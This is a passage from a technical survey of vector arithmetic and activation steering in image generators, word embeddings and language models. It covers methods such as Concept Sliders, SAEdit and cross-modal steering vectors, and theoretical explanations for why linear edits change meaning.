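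One can train a slider on before-and-after pairs of pictures. The model learns to predict the noise in the "before" picture with the slider subtracted, and the noise in the "after" picture with the slider added. Features that the two pictures share don't push the slider's two directions apart. The researchers used the same procedure to carry edits over from StyleGAN, by training on pictures it had generated. One can also train sliders from text. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes such a slider as learning to reproduce a combination of the noise predictions for neutral, positive and negative prompts.

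Each concept needs its own short training run. *CASL* (2026), which used Concept Sliders as a baseline, trained each slider for 1,000 iterations. It switched the slider on only partway through generation to disturb the picture less. Researchers have also applied the method to newer models. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trained a LoRA whose sign switches the lights in a scene on or off.

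### Editing newer generators

SeFa had found directions in GANs by calculating which inputs a layer's weights stretch most. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, applied the idea to the attention layers of diffusion models. Such a layer has three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The first two determine which other parts of the picture each part draws on, and the third determines what it takes from them. The method computes

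C = W_Qᵀ W_Q + W_Kᵀ W_K + W_Vᵀ W_V

and uses the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues as editing directions. It took 3 seconds, compared with 79 for the fastest of four other methods. In 1,500 test edits of faces, it also scored best on keeping the person recognisable and on matching the intended change.

The derivation is rougher than SeFa's, because attention isn't linear. It assumes that the activations vary about equally in all directions, which is most plausible while the picture is still mostly noise. It also uses an approximation that is exact only if each part of the picture attends to a single part. The directions might still work, but the group didn't compare them with random ones. The group tested only U-Net models without text prompts and left newer transformers for later work.

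Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, edited the text that goes into Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both use a text encoder called T5, which turns each token of the prompt into a vector. Simply adding the difference between two prompts often changed other parts of the picture, so the group trained a sparse autoencoder on T5's output. To find a "smiling" direction, the method does the following:

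1. Convert "a man" and "a smiling man" to the sparse autoencoder's entries, most of which are zero.
2. Take the largest value of each entry across the tokens of each prompt.
3. Divide the second prompt's values by the first's, and keep only the entries with the highest ratios.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and extract the direction they have most in common.

Suppose three entries have the values 4, 0.1 and 2 for "a man", and 4, 3 and 2.2 for "a smiling man". The ratios are 1, 30 and 1.1, so the method keeps only the second entry and the direction is (0, 3, 0). An ordinary difference would be (0, 2.9, 0.2), which includes a small change to the third entry.

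The user adds a multiple of this direction to one chosen token. This let the group make one person in a picture of several people older without changing the others. A smile vector in DCGAN's latent space can't be applied to just one person, because a vector in that space describes the whole picture. The same directions worked in both generators, since both take T5's vectors as input.

SAEdit makes the edit stronger as generation proceeds, because early steps fix the layout and later ones add detail. Concept Sliders also often start editing late, while Kwon's and Anand's methods edit early steps. Choosing which steps to edit is much like choosing which layers to edit in StyleGAN, where early layers controlled pose and late ones colour.

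Some recent image generators don't use diffusion. Infinity, for example, is autoregressive, like a language model, and predicts a picture's tokens in 13 rounds, starting with a single token and ending with a 64-by-64 grid. In *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited the text vectors that guide Infinity, an idea they presented as an extension of king − man + woman. In the simplest version, they subtracted the vector for "A" in "A cat" from the average vector for "A fat" in "A fat cat", then added a multiple of the difference.

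For finer control, they learned a direction from one reference picture of a fat cat. Let φ stand for this picture, in the same space as the text vectors. One learned vector has to lead from "a cat" to the picture, and another from "a fat cat" to the same picture. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(φ − average cat) − (φ − average fat cat) = average fat cat − average cat

Subtracting the two vectors cancels the picture's contribution and leaves a difference of means, even though the method uses only one picture. This is exact only if training finds the two ideal vectors. In the group's examples, the "fat" direction made chairs fatter, and a "Sphynx" direction, learned from the hairless cat breed, gradually made a sheep bald and wrinkled.

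A single method can also steer both image generators and language models. LinEAS, which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues introduced in 2025 and Maiorca (2026) includes in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, learns linear edits to the activations of several layers together. These edits move the whole distribution of activations for one kind of example towards that for another, whereas a difference of means matches only the averages. LinEAS has reduced toxic text in language models and steered text-to-image generators, but each model needs its own edits.

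### One vector for text and pictures

A vector can steer both text and pictures only in a model that produces both. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used three such models, UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each generates text and image tokens one at a time, using the same weights for both. Subramani was also an author of the 2022 paper on steering vectors.

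The group studied eight concepts: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, distance, left or right, and colour. For each one, it made 100 pairs of texts and 100 pairs of pictures. A text pair might be "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For a picture pair, an image generator made a neutral picture and an editing model made two versions of it, for example one where the person looks happy and one where they look sad. The researchers checked every picture pair and redid those that failed, which were fewer than 5%.

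They computed each vector as a difference of means. For text, they used the activations at the last token, and for pictures, the average activations over all image tokens. They scaled every vector to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activations of every token the model generated, in a range of early, middle or late layers. They didn't adapt a vector before using it on the other kind of output.

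To measure the effect, they generated steered and unsteered outputs for 20 neutral prompts per concept. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, saw both in random order and chose the one that looked, say, happier. Half of the time the question named the opposite property, so the judge couldn't succeed by picking whichever output looked damaged. A tie counted as a failure. The group averaged the success rate over a range of coefficients and then computed

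recovery = score of the transferred vector / score of the native vector

The native vector comes from the same kind of data as the output. If the native vector scores 0.80 on pictures and a text vector scores 0.60, recovery is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

| Model | Layers | Text vectors on pictures | Picture vectors on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Early | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UniAR | Middle | 0.84 | 0.74 |
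| UniAR | Late | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Early | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Emu3.5 | Middle | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Emu3.5 | Late | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Early | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| Liquid | Middle | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Liquid | Late | 1.24 | 0.91 |

In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the native vectors' effect on pictures, and picture vectors recovered 74% of the native effect on text. The 84% includes left and right, where transfer failed, but the 74% excludes it because even the native text vector barely worked. Without left and right, the figure for pictures rises to 95%, which widens text vectors' lead in these layers.

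A recovery above 1 means that a text vector steered pictures better than a vector made from pictures, but recovery is also higher when the picture vector is weak. Picture vectors averaged 0.83 in UniAR's middle layers and only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Multiplying these averages by the recovery gives rough scores for the text vectors of 0.70 in UniAR and 0.55 in the other two. UniAR's text vectors were therefore probably the best at steering pictures, although their recovery was the lowest.

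The picture vectors may be weak because of how the models encode pictures. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder trained to match language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use encoders trained to reproduce pixels. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the picture vectors for emotion also changed noticeably when the group computed them from different halves of the pairs.

Recovery is also limited because the group chose a separate range of coefficients for each kind of steering, ending just past the point where the output broke down. In Emu3.5, that range went up to 5 for text vectors on pictures but only to 1.5 for picture vectors. Recovery thus compares what each vector can do before it ruins the output, not what the vectors do at equal strength. That is probably the more useful comparison for someone who wants to steer a model.

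### Which concepts transfer

The averages over all models and layers differ widely between concepts:

| Concept | Text vectors on pictures | Picture vectors on text |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Vectors for left and right failed almost everywhere. Even native vectors had only moderate success on pictures in UniAR and minor effects on text in the other two models. Zeng's group had expected this to be the hardest concept, because image generators are known to be bad at spatial relations. The method probably makes it harder, because averaging over all image tokens loses much of the information about where an object is, and adding one vector to every token pushes the left and right sides of the picture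 in the same way. The failure also shows that the judge doesn't count just any disturbance of the picture as a success.

To check the judge against people, the group also had three reviewers judge each of 320 pairs without knowing which output was steered. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority of reviewers was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, this corresponds to agreement on about 77% of the pairs. The judge is therefore reliable enough to show large differences between concepts, but not small ones such as 0.93 against 0.97.

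Steering damaged text more than pictures. Text had about three quarters of its normal fluency at the coefficient where the effect peaked, and its fluency collapsed at slightly higher coefficients. Pictures kept about 90% of their normal quality at a coefficient where the effect was close to its maximum.

In UniAR, the group also tried concepts that seem to apply to only one kind of output. A vector for formal language, made from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", produced images with people in suits and neatly stacked laundry. A vector for the change from English to French sentences gave houses mansard roofs and covered posters in invented French-looking words. It also made people look more feminine, the same kind of entanglement White saw in smile vectors. When applied to text, the French vector made the model answer a German prompt in French, which Turner's group had not managed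 with GPT-2-XL and a single pair of prompts.

To test transfer from pictures to text, the group made a resolution vector from sharp pictures and pixelated copies, much as White had made his blur vector. Steering text towards low resolution produced short, vague descriptions with words like "blurry". One had 36 words, compared with 65 without steering, while other vectors of the same magnitude gave answers of 57 to 73 words. A camera-height vector worked well on pictures but hardly affected text. These are selected examples, so they show that such transfer can happen but not how often.

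### Parallel directions in separate regions

In UniAR's middle layers, pictures and text occupy separate regions even when they express the same emotion. The average happy picture is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad picture. But the step from sad to happy points in a somewhat similar direction in both, so a vector could still transfer between them.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. The sad and happy sentences are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the sad and happy pictures are at (0, 50) and (1, 50). The happy picture is 50 units from the happy sentence and only 1 from the sad picture, but the step from sad to happy is (1, 0) for both sentences and pictures. The four points form a parallelogram, like those for king, queen, man and woman.

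In practice, the text and picture vectors for a concept are far from perfectly parallel. In UniAR's middle layers, the cosine between them was 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion and 0.31 for age, but close to zero for size and distance. Across concepts and layers in UniAR, a higher cosine was associated with better transfer from text to pictures (rank correlation 0.76).

Similar directions can't be the whole explanation, though. In UniAR, the distance vectors transferred well both ways, with recoveries of 0.85 and 0.96, although the cosine between them was only 0.03. In Emu3.5, nearly all the cosines were close to zero, and text vectors still steered its pictures. Perhaps different directions can produce the same change, or later layers turn the added text vector into something that affects pictures. Zeng's group didn't test either possibility.

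### Why an earlier study found transfer in only one direction

Wang and Li (2026) reported that text vectors steer pictures well but picture vectors hardly steer text. According to Zeng and colleagues, that earlier study differed from theirs in three ways. It mainly used BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating language and images. It made both kinds of vector from short texts instead of pairs of pictures. It also tested text output with short-answer questions, which give a model less room to express a mood than a description of a day in the city does.

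The two results conflict less than they first appear to. In the early and middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, picture vectors recovered only 37% to 59% of the native effect on text, while text vectors did better than native ones on pictures, which is much the same asymmetry that Wang and Li found. It nearly disappeared in the late layers, where recovery on text rose to 91% in Liquid and 87% in Emu3.5. In UniAR, it depended on the layer. Testing only the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid might well have led to the same conclusion as Wang and Li's.

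The model's design probably explains part of the rest. Kang and colleagues (2026) trained unified models on either understanding or generating images and checked whether the other ability improved. It improved consistently in models with a fully shared transformer and a single image encoder, but little or not at all in loosely coupled models. BAGEL is closer to the loosely coupled models because it has separate weights. But Kang and colleagues tested the effects of training rather than of adding a vector, and the two steering studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

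## Why should adding vectors change meaning at all?

Reed's group trained a network specifically to do arithmetic on pictures. Most of the other models in this history learned only to predict words or produce plausible pictures, yet arithmetic worked on them too. The best explanations are for word vectors, because researchers can calculate what their training aims for. But part of the success with words came from how researchers tested the arithmetic.

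### How much of the word arithmetic is real

In the standard analogy test, none of the three input words can be the answer. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed this restriction and found that the word nearest to C + B − A was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) did the same with Mikolov's questions, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. A typical wrong answer was "man is to king as woman is to king".

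The ban also distorted a well-known example of bias. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the usual program returns "nurse", but without the ban it returns "doctor". Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they consider analogies a bad way to find them.

Even with the ban, a correct answer may depend little on the arithmetic. When Linzen ignored A and B and picked the nearest neighbour of C, he got 70% of the plurals right. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still got 45%. So "banana is to bananas" mostly works because a plural is close to its singular. Over all 14 kinds of question, the nearest neighbour was right 24% of the time and the full method 60%, so the difference vector does contribute.

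Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar measured that contribution directly in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020). For each of 40 relations, they took up to 50 word pairs, computed the difference between the two word vectors in each pair, and checked how parallel the differences were. They then shuffled the pairs, so that France might go with Beijing, and checked again. The last column shows how often two true differences were more parallel than two shuffled ones, where 50% is chance.

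| Kind of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | True pairs more parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 85% |
| Word formation, such as adding "un-" | 0.156 | 0.088 | 68% |
| Facts, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 56% |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 54% |

The regularity is real but much weaker than the usual parallelogram drawing suggests, since a cosine of 0.295 is an angle of 73°. For facts, shuffling the pairs hardly matters, because the country vectors lie in one region and the capital vectors in another. Any step from a country to a capital therefore points in roughly the same direction, even if the capital is the wrong one.

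The same distinction applies to faces. If smiling and unsmiling faces lie in separate regions, adding the difference between their means will move a face from one region to the other. Keeping the person the same is a stronger requirement, like reaching Paris rather than any capital.

### From word counts to parallelograms

Mikolov's program, word2vec, learns from which words occur near each other. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

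PMI(x, w) = log [ p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of two words, PMI(x, w), is zero if x and w occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour (context word). Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training pushes the dot product of x's word vector and w's context vector towards PMI(x, w) minus a constant.

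Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, used this to prove an older conjecture. Suppose that for every context word w,

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) = p(w | man) / p(w | woman)

If "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", for example, it must also be four times as common near "man" as near "woman". Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

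PMI(king, w) − PMI(queen, w) = PMI(man, w) − PMI(woman, w)

Replacing each PMI with its dot product gives

(king − queen − man + woman) · (context vector of w) = 0

This holds for every w. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them, so king − queen = man − woman. The proof also works in reverse, so the parallelogram holds exactly when the ratios match. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the PMI values perfectly, which real vectors don't.

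The same group found a condition that can be tested on real text. Under further assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so this quantity has to be the same for Paris and France as for Berlin and Germany. Across 14 relations, accuracy was lower where the quantity varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy was 95.4% for capitals of well-known countries but only 9.2% for currencies. In Wikipedia, a typical country appeared with its capital thousands of times but with its currency only 19 times, which makes the estimate for currencies very noisy.

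That evidence is moderate. The correlation between the quantity and the actual squared distances was only about 0.5, and the accuracy figures come from the test that doesn't allow the input words as answers.

### Why would the ratios match?

The proof moves the puzzle from vectors to text, since it doesn't explain why "king" and "queen" should differ in the same way as "man" and "woman". Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, tried to answer this with paraphrases. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to surround them. They derived

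queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is small if text containing both "king" and "woman" has the same surrounding words as text containing both "queen" and "man". The dependence error arises when the words in a pair occur together more or less often than they would by chance, and it can cancel if this effect is similar in both pairs.

The equation is sound, but the errors aren't small in practice. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested it on 100 million characters of Wikipedia in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. Only 16% of the word sets they needed occurred together within five words. When they ranked the supposed paraphrase for each of those sets against 100 million other word pairs, typically more than a million were closer. Yet vectors trained on the same text solved analogies about as well as expected, so close paraphrases can't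 be the reason.

A simpler account comes from Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute independently multiplies the chance of two words occurring together. Suppose sharing an attribute multiplies this chance by 1.5 and differing in it multiplies it by 0.5. Near "princess", which is royal and female, the factors are:

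| Word | Royal | Female | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| king | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If "queen" is three times as likely as "king" near a given context word, then "woman" is also three times as likely as "man" near it. The two ratios match for every context word because royalty multiplies the likelihoods of "king" and "queen" by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. In logarithms, each attribute adds a fixed amount, and the word vectors add in the same way.

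This theory also explains a strange earlier result. Analogies between male and female words still work after every direct co-occurrence of such pairs, like "king" with "queen", is deleted from the data. In the model, the evidence for an attribute is spread over all the other words, so deleting the pairs removes little of it. With 20 attributes, there are about a million possible words. The main patterns in the co-occurrence table then have a strength of about a million, and deleting the pairs changes the table by only about a thousand. When Korchinski's group repeated the deletion on Wikipedia counts, accuracy hardly fell. Vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios also did better than vectors built from the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

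The independence is an idealisation, because words like "bank" have several meanings and some attributes only apply to words that already have another attribute. Still, this is the most convincing of the explanations for words, because it derives the matching ratios from an assumption about text and has passed tests on real text.

### What smoothness explains in an image generator

A DCGAN has no table of co-occurrences, so one needs another argument. The obvious one is that the generator is smooth. For a short step,

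G(z + αv) ≈ G(z) + α J(z) v

where J(z) is the table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. Doubling a short step doubles the change, and taking two short steps adds their changes. Small edits therefore behave like addition in any smooth generator, even an untrained one that draws only noise.

But J depends on z, so the same step can have opposite effects at different points, even if the generator is smooth. One example is a toy generator with one input and one output, G(z) = z². At z = 1, a step of 0.1 raises the output by 0.21, close to the straight-line estimate of 0.2. A step of 1 raises it by 3, but the estimate is 2. At z = −1, a step of 0.1 lowers the output by 0.19.

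Smoothness therefore can't explain why a vector computed from some faces adds a smile to others. It also doesn't account for the full step from an average unsmiling face to an average smiling one, because that step may be large. For one smile vector v to work on many faces, the image change J(z)v has to increase the smile at thousands of different points z, even though it alters different pixels each time.

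Part of the answer may be that most generators have a linear first layer, which SeFa uses. Adding a given vector to the latent code therefore shifts that layer's output by the same amount for every face. The later layers still have to turn that shift into a smile each time. Training may favour a generator that does so, because reusing one mechanism for all smiles takes less capacity than learning a separate one for each kind of face. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a derivation like the one for words. The prior doesn't help explain it either, since by Locatello's theorem another generator can produce the same pictures from the same prior even though each of its latent numbers mixes several properties.

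### Concept Algebra

In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) give a formal theory for generators that draw from a text prompt. They define a concept as something about a picture that matters to a person writing its caption. A prompt gives a probability for each value of each concept. For instance, the prompt "a person" leaves the person's sex open, so each sex has some probability.

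They represent a prompt x by its score, which is the direction in which to change a picture y so that it fits the prompt better:

s(y) = gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to y

A diffusion model already computes this, because the noise it predicts is the score times a negative number that depends on the noise level.

The theory's main condition is causal separability, which means that the picture can be split into a part that depends only on one concept, a part that depends only on the others, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the picture is then a product of separate factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score. This is the same reasoning as for words, with parts of a picture in place of attributes.

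To change a portrait of a mathematician to the Fauvist style, the method works as follows:

1. Write several prompts that differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style".
2. Subtract one prompt's score from each of the others. The differences span the "style" subspace.
3. Replace the part of the portrait's score that lies in this subspace with the corresponding part of the score for "Fauvism style".
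4. Use the result for one denoising step, then repeat with the new picture.

If the first of two coordinates were the style subspace, and the portrait scored (1, 5) and Fauvism (4, −2), the edited score would be (4, 5). A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so two prompts are enough for male and female. Style has many more values, but it may consist of simpler properties. Five palettes and four kinds of brushstroke make 20 styles, but if the two properties affect the picture separately, the subspace needs at most 4 + 3 = 7 dimensions.

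Wang and colleagues also describe where this should fail. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of a picture shows "male" regardless of species. When the researchers tried to change sex and species separately, the method failed as expected. GANSpace's "wrinkles" edit, which aged adults but not children, may have had a similar problem, since growing older looks different at different ages.

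The second condition concerns the prompts. If the prompts for "man" and "woman" also differ in clothing, the subspace will include clothing, the same kind of problem that White's smile vector had. The prompt writer has to prevent this through careful wording, which would not help in the deer example.

Concept Algebra does not fully explain why a fixed smile vector works. It computes a new concept subspace at every denoising step because the subspace depends on the current picture. Concepts can therefore add up in the score even if no single vector works for every face.

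### Reading and steering in a language model

The usual explanation for steering vectors is the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. Park, Choe and Veitch gave the hypothesis a precise form that, according to Ostermann and colleagues, starts from two definitions, one tied to reading a concept with a linear classifier and the other to steering.

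Both concern the model's last step, where it compares a vector for the context with a vector for each possible next word. The logarithm of the odds between two words is a dot product:

log [ p(queen | context) / p(king | context) ] = context · (queen − king)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing a male word to a female one adds (1, 1) to its vector, and changing an English word to a French one adds (0, 1). The dot product of a context's vector with (1, 1) then measures how strongly the context favours female words, and the dot product with (0, 1) measures how strongly it favours French ones. Adding (1, 1) to the context would raise the female score by 2, but it would also raise the French score by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the female score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged, so (1, 0) is the direction to use for steering.

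Park's group joined the two with what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states it as a change of coordinates:

new word vector = A (word vector − constant), new context vector = A⁻ᵀ (context vector)

Here A is an invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The two changes cancel in the dot product, and the constant shifts every word's score equally, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the example, we can replace each word vector (a, b) with (a, b − a) and each context vector (a, b) with (a + b, b). The French direction for words is now (0, 1). The female direction for words is now (1, 0) and the steering direction is still (1, 0), so the same vector can be used for reading and steering.

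This may be one reason good detectors are often poor steering vectors. It also means that the ordinary cosine between two concept vectors can mislead, at least at the last step, because an equally good set of coordinates would give a different cosine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. That choice affects whether two concepts count as perpendicular, but it may not affect whether a direction steers a concept.

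Ostermann and colleagues report that Park's group found such directions for a wide range of concepts in LLaMA-2. However, the definitions apply to the end of the network, and most steering happens in the middle, before many non-linear steps.

### How training could produce straight directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes linear structure to training. It models text as generated by hidden concepts and argues that the task of predicting the next word, together with the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find, favours representing those concepts as directions.

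The formula for log-odds shows how the task could do this. Suppose that changing a context from male to female raises the odds of "queen" over "king", "aunt" over "uncle" and "actress" over "actor" by the same factor. The step between the two contexts must then have the same dot product with the difference between the word vectors in each pair. If this is true of many contexts, their steps must agree in every direction that these differences span. The steps could vary in other directions without affecting these odds, but gradient descent tends not to add components that aren't needed to fit the data.

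The argument holds only if the factors are about equal in different contexts, much as Korchinski's holds only if attributes act independently. It fits broad properties such as language or sentiment better than behaviours like sycophancy, where the right word depends on what the user has just said. In Tan's and Braun's results, some behaviours had no consistent direction, as one would expect if the condition often fails.

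### Circles, and the danger of allowing any shape

Some concepts don't fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, argues that language models also use features with two or more dimensions. The standard example is the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, each a seventh of a turn from the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. As with Reed's rotating shapes, no single vector can work for every step.

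A circle only partly conflicts with the hypothesis. It lies in a flat plane, so one can still find the plane with linear methods and rotate within it. One can also steer towards Friday by adding the vector from the centre of the circle to Friday. The circle does contradict the stronger claim that every concept is one direction, and that moving further along it adds more of the concept.

Allowing concepts to take any shape would make them too easy to find. Ostermann and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that some claims about how a model's representations correspond to concepts become uninformative once the linear restriction is relaxed. If a model gives each of 1,000 prompts a different activation, a flexible enough function can turn those activations into any 1,000 labels, including random ones. We would then learn nothing about the model by saying that it "represents"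 the labels.

Linear findings can still be spurious. In a 1,600-dimensional space, such as GPT-2-XL's residual stream, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labeled. A linear finding therefore means little until it holds on new examples and beats random labels or random directions.

### What a successful edit proves

If adding a vector makes a model's text more loving, and random vectors of the same length don't, then the vector has a causal effect on the output, at that layer and for the kinds of prompt tested. A classifier can't show this, because it can detect information that the model never uses.

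A direction that makes the text more loving may not be the one the model uses to represent love. Suppose the later layers respond to h₁ + h₂, where h₁ tracks how loving the text is and h₂ is always zero in normal use. Adding 1 to h₂ then has the same effect as adding 1 to h₁, even though the model never uses h₂. A working vector will also still work if we add a component that the later layers ignore. Real models behave somewhat like this, since Zeng's group and Braun both found that quite different directions can have similar effects.

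Upchurch's edits are evidence that VGG-19's activations contain information about a face's age, but not that the network uses that information to recognise objects.

A stronger case needs at least two more observations. First, in normal use, the activations should vary along the direction as the concept varies, which rules out h₂ in the example. Second, removing that variation should remove the concept from the model's ordinary output, while removing a similar amount of variation along other directions should not. Bau's work on trees in pictures of churches came close to this, because it checked both when the feature maps were active and what disappeared without them. This kind of test can still miss a concept that the model stores in two places, because the second copy can take over when the first is removed.

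Ostermann and colleagues write that steering methods meet the criteria for causal interventions because they target specific causal variables. A successful edit alone shows that the vector affects the output, but not that it is the model's own variable for the concept. Their weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common enough to make steering useful, doesn't require the vector to be that variable. Someone who only wants more cheerful text can use any vector that works and has tolerable side effects. But learning how the model represents cheerfulness, or being sure that subtracting a vector has removed a behaviour completely, requires evidence that the vector matches the model's own variable.
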